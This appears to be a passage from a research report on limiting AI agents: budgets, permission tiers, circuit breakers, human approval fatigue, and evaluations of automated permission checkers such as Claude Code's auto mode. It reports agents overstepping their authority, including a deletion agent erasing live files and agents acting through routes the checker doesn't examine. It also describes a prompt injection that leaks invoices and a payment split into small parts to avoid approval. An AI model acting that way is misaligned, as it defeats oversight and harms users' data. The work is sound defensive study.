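| Model | Cost without budget | Cost with budget | Change from budget | Change from sharing demand |
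|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% | −18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% | −25% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | −3% | −7% |

Teams of students averaged 3,207. The detailed results list the last model as Qwen2.5 3B, so its identity is uncertain.

The 3% figure understates what a budget can do for a capable model. In a 25-week game, which gave mistakes more time to build up, the budget cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22%. It also cut the cost of the worst of 30 runs by 45% and reduced the variation between runs from 26% of the average to 12%.

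### Why a crude cap worked

The costly mistakes in this game were all orders that were far too large, so a program could recognise them by their size without knowing why the agent had placed them. The cap also protected other agents, since an order that the wholesaler couldn't place never reached the distributor. It left plenty of room for sensible orders because whoever set it knew the total demand in advance.

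Few of these conditions hold for the deletion agent. Deleting the only copy of the customer records may be a single small action, well within any budget. A cap on quantity limits how much damage a runaway agent can do, but it applies equally to right and wrong deletions.

Other remedies sometimes worked better than the budget. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69% when it was given five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, compared with 39% under the budget. More advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. Training Qwen-3 4B on the costs of the whole chain reduced its average cost in the 25-week game from 1,585 to 952, and adding the budget afterwards helped only a little more. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. For a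 company that can't retrain its model, the budget is the easiest of these remedies to apply.

### Whether the budget moved costs elsewhere

A cap on orders could leave customers waiting longer. The game charges twice as much for late deliveries as for stock, so the fall in total cost already accounts for any longer waits. But Long and colleagues report only total costs, so we can't tell whether waits grew. For example, suppose the game charges 0.5 per case-week of stock and 1 per case-week of waiting. If a budget removed 1,000 case-weeks of stock and added 300 case-weeks of waiting, the total would fall by 500 − 300 = 200 even though customers waited longer.

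The game also leaves out some harms that a real shortage would cause. A customer who can't get beer waits for it and never buys from another shop. The game also assigns no cost to shortages that begin after the last week.

A fixed budget is most likely to cause harm if conditions change after it is set. If customers wanted 432 cases instead of the expected 144, an agent with a budget for 288 would fall at least 144 short, unless it already had some in stock. Long and colleagues warn that tight limits can stop agents from responding to real changes in demand or supply, while loose ones give little protection. Tightening the budget because demand had become volatile would have made this shortage worse.

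### Limits for agents on live systems

Engineers commonly keep three versions of a system: one for development, one for rehearsing changes (staging), and one that customers use (production). In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) sets an agent's permissions according to which version of the system it is working on. The design is for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers.

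| What the agent does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads data | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Proposes a change | Runs | Runs | Runs, but a person must accept the change |
| Makes a change | Runs | Runs and notifies people | Needs approval |
| Deletes something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

These tiers set friction by the stakes, using the label "production" to mark high stakes, and don't account for how well the agent knows the system. An agent faces the same friction in production on its first day as after a year, and it can change a development system it has never seen without asking anyone. The label can also mislead. In the September case, a test copy contained pointers to live files. Podala Narasimha's rule would still have required approval for the deletion, but an engineer who believed that the folder held only copies might well have approved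 it.

The design also limits each agent's tool calls, its spending and the number of changes it can make in a given period. Some rules depend on the details of a command. For example, an agent can change how many copies of a program are running but can't reduce the number to zero. The cluster's control program enforces that rule, so it applies even to an agent with stolen credentials.

An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, guards against mistakes that are harmless once but harmful when repeated. For example, if a database fault keeps making a shop's checkout fail, an agent might restart the checkout again and again, which makes the outage worse. The circuit breaker stops the agent after several failed repairs of the same program, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that set off the alert. The agent then has to hand the problem to a person. Podala Narasimha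 considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, since they can happen without an attack. The design is a proposal, with no measurements of how many incidents it would prevent or how much work it would delay.

In the same case, a limit of 100 deletions a minute would have let the agent erase only about 170 live files in the 103 seconds it took to erase all 48,218. Erasing the rest would have taken eight hours. A rate limit gives someone a chance to notice the mistake, but if nobody is watching, it only delays the deletions. The 7,300 deletions that the agent was supposed to make would also have taken 73 minutes. A budget of twice the expected number of deletions, like the one in the Beer Game, would have stopped the agent after 14,600 deletions instead of about 55,550.

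Both limits have to count files and not commands, because one command can erase a folder with thousands of files in it.

### Limits that respond to volatility

A company could also tighten a cap when conditions become unstable, for example by allowing an agent 20 changes an hour when traffic to the shop is steady and five when it is fluctuating. Long and colleagues tested only a fixed budget, and Podala Narasimha's automatic stop responds to the agent's recent failures rather than to volatility in its environment. Neither work therefore shows whether a cap that tightens with volatility prevents more harm than a fixed one.

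Stock exchanges have for decades used limits that respond to large price movements. The United States adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

China introduced a tighter circuit breaker in January 2016, which *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) uses as a leading example. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. The fall reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the whole trading session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended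 the rule that day.

Chen and colleagues explain how the approach of a halt can hasten selling:

1. Optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is manageable while they can sell whenever the price falls.
2. A halt would lock them in, and a further fall during it could leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell before the price reaches the threshold.
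3. The people left to buy are more pessimistic and will pay only a lower price.
4. The price falls closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining borrowers more reason to sell.

The rule thus makes a fall large enough to trigger the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. In the model, a tighter threshold makes the very largest daily price ranges rarer but raises volatility within the day. The magnet effect also makes the threshold hard to choose. Investors behave differently once the rule is in force, so records from before then underestimate how often it will trigger a halt.

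Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study of trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, which found that volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market neared a halt. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the halt caused the volatility, since whatever makes prices fall sharply may also make them unstable. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that one limit can strengthen the pull of another. In a small group of stocks, the pull of each stock's own price ceiling increased sixfold, by one measure, when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that China's halts, which occurred on two days, failed to calm the market and delayed the process by which trading settles on a price.

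### The case for halts

A pause can give people time to find out what is happening instead of reacting to rumours. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, just short of the 10% that would have triggered a trading halt at the time. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), from the American exchange operator IEX, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better, and regulators later lowered the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the four American halts of March 2020 and found them effective, though it has an interest in that finding because its members run the halts.

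Hui Chen, the lead author of the theory, however, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the March 2020 halts and would probably have been fine without them. In the published version of the theory, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more good when they are mostly speculating irrationally, and more harm when they are trading to share risk.

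### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The magnet effect occurs only when participants can see a limit coming and gain by acting before it arrives. A single deletion agent that doesn't know its quota has no reason to hurry. The danger is greater when several agents share one quota and each can see how much is left, because an agent that waits may find that the others have used it up. Something similar happens in supply chains. Long and colleagues cite earlier research that lists rationing among the causes of exaggerated orders, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need. A company could keep its agents from racing each other by giving each one a separate quota.

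The market research also bears on whether caps should tighten as volatility rises. Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, because tight ones would keep interrupting ordinary trading. Chen also advises them to look for direct evidence of disorder, such as trading that has stopped working properly, and not rely on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers some theoretical support for a volatility trigger, since basing a halt on the level of volatility reduces the harmful side effects of basing it on price. That supports using volatility to decide when to stop trading, but it doesn't imply that the limit should be tight.

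By the same reasoning, an agent that manages a shop's servers needs more freedom on a busy sale day, when it may have to make many legitimate changes. A better reason to cut its allowance would be evidence that its own changes are failing or that it is acting on outdated information.

An automatic stop can also do damage by leaving a job half done. A trading halt leaves completed trades intact, but an agent that hits its limit while moving a database may leave half the records on each server. The program that enforces the limit should therefore check before a job starts that the remaining allowance covers the whole job, or reserve enough for the agent to undo what it has done.

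## What human approvers do with requests

An agent that reaches a limit usually has to ask a person for permission to continue. The request prevents harm only if the person examines it. Suppose the deletion agent proposes ten bad deletions in a month. If the engineer examines half of the requests and recognises 80% of the bad ones among them, the gate stops four bad deletions (10 × 0.5 × 0.8). If the engineer approves everything unread, the gate stops none and only slows the agent down. People tend to examine a smaller share of requests over time, because after approving many harmless ones they expect the next to be harmless too.

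### How people use Claude Code's approval prompts

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people approve 93% of these requests. The company adds that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but it gives no measurement of this.

Many users eventually switch the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

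Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit this, but they don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who is watching also has to react in time, and the deletions in the September case took less than two minutes. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

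The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the summary of the study that Kostov reposted. The study's main text gives the same ratio for the most complex tasks compared with the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, as the models in *HiL-Bench* often did. People were also less involved in harder work at companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, where a person had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

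### What a 93% approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do harm. One engineer refuses those 20 and 50 harmless but clumsy ones. A second engineer refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all 20 harmful ones. Both approve 93% of the requests, so the approval rate doesn't show which of them caught the harmful ones.

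The two engineers differ in their miss rate, the share of actions that a reviewer should block but allows. It is 0% for the first engineer and 100% for the second. To measure it, a company has to know which requests were harmful, and it can find out by auditing old approvals or planting harmful requests of its own. Other signs are weaker. Approving a long command within a second suggests that the engineer didn't read it, but a slow approval may only mean that the engineer was away.

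*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people may not notice or admit it. But 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 76.6% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many reviewers therefore already try to pay more attention when a request is unfamiliar or the stakes are higher, provided that the request looks unusual.

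### Experiments with harmful requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice harmful requests that look harmless. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

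Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
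| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but people took at least twice as long with the two fullest prompts as with the shortest one. The difference between those two prompts could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

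These results also show that a high approval rate reveals little about how well people catch harmful requests. If only one request in 100 were harmful and people answered at the rates in the top row, they would approve about 91% of all requests, including more than half of the harmful ones. In practice they might miss more, because half the requests in the study were harmful, which gave participants good reason to keep looking.

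In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the requests for those seven actions. Nearly nine in ten let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Some approvals may have been real choices, since a traveller might welcome the call, but the user hadn't asked the agent to delete the timesheet.

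People often fail to notice that an attacker has taken control of an agent, even when the interface warns them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with manipulated agents. Those who saw one general warning at the start noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who saw a constant reminder and 25.0% for those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious.

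### How attention fades

The best evidence on fading attention comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed visible checks in another third, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the rest. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

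Programmers' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents did not help.

A visible failure made people more alert, though apparently not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a company that adds reviews after an error can't assume that its reviewers will stay alert through all of them.

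Field data cover longer periods but have no planted errors. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' code.

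The data include no measure of code quality, so they can't show whether people approved more of the agents' code with fewer comments because the code improved, which would be reasonable, or because they paid less attention. Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval fits the data better, because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but better code would also need fewer comments.

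A company could separate them by planting errors in its own approval requests:

1. Engineers write harmful requests that resemble real ones, such as a request to clear out a test folder containing pointers to live files.
2. A program mixes them at random into the reviewers' ordinary requests. If a reviewer approves a planted request, the program records the answer but runs nothing.
3. The company compares miss rates early and late in a shift, and between new and experienced reviewers.

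If the miss rate is high from the first request, the prompts probably lack information, but if it rises as reviewers handle more requests, they are losing attention. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% with reasonable certainty takes about 80 planted errors early and 80 late. At one planted error per 100 requests, that means 16,000 requests, so the company would have to combine results from a whole team. Planting errors more often would give an answer sooner, but it would also keep reviewers more alert than they are in normal work. None of the experiments above lasted more than one session, so they did not measure the effect of months of approvals.

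### How tripling requests can lower the number caught

Extra requests can do harm even when the approver's attention doesn't fade. Suppose an engineer has an hour a day for approvals, and a proper check takes two minutes and catches 80% of bad actions. The agent proposes four bad actions a day. The approval gate covers the riskiest commands, which include three of those actions. To catch the fourth, the company extends the gate to lower-risk commands, which triples the number of requests. The engineer still has time to check only 30, and approves the rest unread.

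| | Original gate | Extended gate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 30 | 90 |
| Bad actions among them | 3 | 4 |
| Requests checked | 30 | 30 |
| Bad actions caught | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Bad actions carried out, including any outside the gate | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The extended gate covers every bad action but catches fewer than half as many as the original gate. If the engineer checks a random third of the requests, the extended gate would catch as many as the original only if the 60 new requests contained six bad actions, the same rate as among the original 30. The engineer could instead spend 40 seconds on each of the 90 requests, but would then have to catch 60% of the bad actions to match the original gate.

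Approvers who check only some requests can miss dangerous ones, because these often don't look dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### A strong alert in medicine

If people approve ordinary requests with little scrutiny, a company might make dangerous actions much harder to approve. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this approach on prescriptions in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. When a clinician in one group ordered both drugs, the computer showed a "nearly hard stop", an alert that came close to blocking the order. In the other group, a pharmacist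 raised the concern, as was usual practice.

In the trial, an alert counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) succeeded, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians wrote roughly 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and only 342 of them, or 4%, set off an alert.

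The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received one of the drugs late. None of them came to harm. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have changed about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert changed roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the count of changed orders doesn't measure.

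The trial is clear evidence that strong friction can change what experts do and can move harm to people who need the blocked action. Nearly all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, but in one, surgical infections rose after hospital staff introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. An approval gate for agents therefore needs a quick way through for urgent cases.

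### Asking less often

Too many approval requests can lead users to approve actions automatically, leaving no human check on the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

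But cutting the number of requests doesn't by itself make people answer the remaining ones better. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight routine actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These people spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the group that decided on everything. But they approved the seven no less often (46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3%). The session lasted only about 11 minutes, however, so it could hardly show the benefit of sparing people hundreds of requests.

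A third group set standing rules before the simulated day began. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each person chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on each one. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already settled. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because Yan recruited some of this group later than the others.

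*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation of approval fatigue, in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best rule for when to ask depended on how strong this fatigue was assumed to be, and reducing the number of prompts helped only if the important ones remained. In another test, an attacker split a large payment into small ones that needed no approval. The attack always worked until the researchers limited the total, after which it always failed. A limit on the total can therefore protect against many small actions that no reviewer would see.

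*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, compares several ways to reduce fatigue. Only one of them, asking more when the risk is higher, is said to offer both low fatigue and high security, and the survey found no product that had adopted it. Companies have begun to use models instead of people to check permissions, which removes the fatigue but introduces different errors.

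The evidence for better prompts is stronger than the evidence for fewer prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the fullest prompt as with the shortest. They also took twice as long to answer it, so it is practical for a company only if requests are few. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours. It makes sense to combine the two remedies, using limits or an isolated test environment for routine work and saving detailed prompts for actions that could do lasting damage.

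### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can show its whole plan at the start and ask for one approval, as the coding agent Devin and others do. The engineer can then see how the steps fit together, which a single command doesn't show, and gets one request instead of forty for a forty-step plan.

However, a plan gives approvers little information about what each step will affect. In the September case, an engineer would have approved the plan, and the agent would still have erased the live files, because nobody knew that the test copy contained pointers to them. In a volatile environment, a plan can also go out of date before the agent finishes it.

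An intermediate option is for the agent to stop for approval at a few points during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end. That preference doesn't show that they caught more errors, and none of these studies compared the miss rates of people approving plans and people approving steps. In unfamiliar environments, the company could approve the plan but require a new request whenever the agent meets something the plan didn't mention, such as an unknown kind of folder.

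### Permissions that expire

Many products offer an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a standing permission so that the agent doesn't have to ask again. But the permission may outlast the reason for it. An engineer who lets the agent delete files on a test machine may forget that the permission exists by the time the agent moves to a live server. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may have given them out of fatigue.

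Putting an expiry date on permissions limits this problem but brings back some of the requests. If an engineer has granted 20 permissions and all of them expire every night, the agent will make up to 20 extra requests a day, most of them for things that haven't changed. People would soon approve these requests by reflex.

It may be better for a permission to end when the circumstances change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes something similar for whole agents. A company's evidence that an agent is reliable would lapse after a set period, or sooner if the company updated the model, added tools or gave the agent wider access. If single permissions ended this way, agents would make few requests in a stable environment and more in a changing one, but someone or something would have to detect the changes. None of these studies tested whether expiring permissions of either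 kind reduce harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest changing the reviewers instead, by rotating them and sending long runs of approvals to a second person. These ideas are also untested, and a new reviewer may be more alert but know less about the system.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so the requirement could cover one that screens job applicants but probably not one that clears out old files.

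The article doesn't require approval for every action or set a maximum miss rate. It has stricter rules for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most of these cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to as late as December 2027.

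Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to decide in advance which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval, and to check that human oversight stays effective over time. In the United States, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*.

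Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe specific forms of oversight. It says that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has an interest in this position because it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer interruptions. But the experiments support the narrower point that approval is weak evidence that a person has exercised judgment.

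A regulator could require evidence that the approvals work. Under the scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a bank that says a person approves every important action would have to show the approver exactly what each action will affect, and its claim would fail if the approval logs showed reflexive acceptance. Logs that record only approvals and refusals can't show whether acceptance was reflexive, since the two engineers who each approved 93% of requests would have identical totals. The bank would need to log planted errors and report how many its reviewers caught.

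## Automated permission checkers

A permission checker is a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a human approver. It avoids approval fatigue, and a company can measure its miss rate by running recorded requests through it, which is far easier than measuring a person's.

The best-documented checker is Claude Code's auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start new sessions in auto mode on every plan.

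### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes the route that each proposed action takes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing every shell command, because the most dangerous commands would then bypass the checker.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later with version control.
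3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a quick filter. A model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick filter objects, the model goes over the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in a person. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the session.

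A false block therefore usually costs a retry and doesn't interrupt the user.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, because the explanations could lead it to approve something it shouldn't and a file could contain an attacker's instructions. The checker therefore has less information about the target. If the deletion agent proposes to delete folder 4812, the checker can't determine whether a search showed that the folder was abandoned or the agent made up the number. When Anthropic included the missing material, the checker did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request.

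The checker is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real "overeager" actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

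| | False blocks in ordinary work | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 810 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions. If the agent also attempts ten overeager actions over the same period, the reasoning stage lets about one more of them through. This is worthwhile unless that action does as much harm as 800 false blocks, which it might on a server that holds the only copy of the customer records. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. The miss rate is also uncertain. It was measured at 17% on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

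In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker might treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

People did much worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands in Anthropic's own comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, while auto mode's stayed flat. But the testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study also didn't test whether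 auto mode could recognise an ordinary-looking action that the user hadn't authorised.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Requests that leave their limits unstated

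*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stored files. In each, the agent may act on some targets but must leave similar ones alone, such as a colleague's job.

The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode allowed 81% of those it should have blocked. This was partly because 93 of the 253 changes took a route that the checker didn't examine. When a checker covers only some kinds of action, an agent can achieve the same effect through other kinds, and it may do so without intending to avoid the checker.

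The checker also did badly on the 160 changes it did examine. It missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it blocked forbidden and permitted changes about equally often. It was stricter when a request concerned a high-impact system. Across all 253 changes, the miss rate fell from 88.1% on low-impact systems to 74.7% on high-impact ones, but the rate of false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

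*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., November 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks. The figures cover only actions that reached the checker. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of permitted ones; Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%; and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

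The researchers then replayed the recorded actions, without carrying them out, to see what would help. Stronger models from the same companies did no better in two of the products. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35.

With the stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Switching to the stronger model also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from another benchmark.

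More information about the targets didn't reduce misses either. Across nine models using a common checking procedure, the miss rate was 58% without tool outputs, 62% with them, and 59% when the models also received each target's current details, such as its owner. The extra information did reduce false blocks, from 25% to 16%.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files and the checker agreed. Knowing who owned the files wouldn't have helped, because nobody had said that colleagues' files were off limits.

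### Writing the scope down

Yang and colleagues next added one statement of scope to each request, which gave conditions but didn't list the permitted files. For example, a statement might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to one part of the software. The table shows the effect on each product. The error rates come from replaying the same recorded actions, and the last column comes from rerunning all the tasks from the start.

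| Product | Misses | False blocks | Tasks that ended in the right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 21% → 49% |

In the reruns, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts, whereas 91 attempts in the original runs had ended with out-of-scope changes. The agents followed the statement themselves, so the checker had nothing to catch. The fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance, but the other changes in error rates were too large to be.

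Much of the uncertainty in these tasks was about what the user had authorised. A stricter checker can't resolve that uncertainty. It can only block more permitted actions along with the forbidden ones. Clearly stating what the user had authorised reduced both wrongly blocked actions and missed forbidden ones. With the scope stated, adding tool outputs cut the nine models' average miss rate from 9% to 2%, because the models could now check a job's owner against a rule about owners.

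Asking about scope can also take much less of a user's time than approving each action. Yang and colleagues needed eight different statements for all 128 tasks. The engineer could answer one question at the start, such as "Only your team's files, and only on the test server?", instead of approving every deletion.

Agents may not ask that question unprompted. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of maintenance requests, many of them vague, with approvals switched off. The agents tended to guess, and when they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 56–68% of runs, depending on the product and model. Unclear targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing.

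Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the answer key, so the experiment tested stated scope under the most favorable conditions. A real engineer might forget a condition or get one wrong, and the experiment didn't test incomplete statements. Yang and colleagues do cite a study in which only the user's intended environment was clarified, and agents still chose wrong targets in 40–49% of the runs that changed anything.

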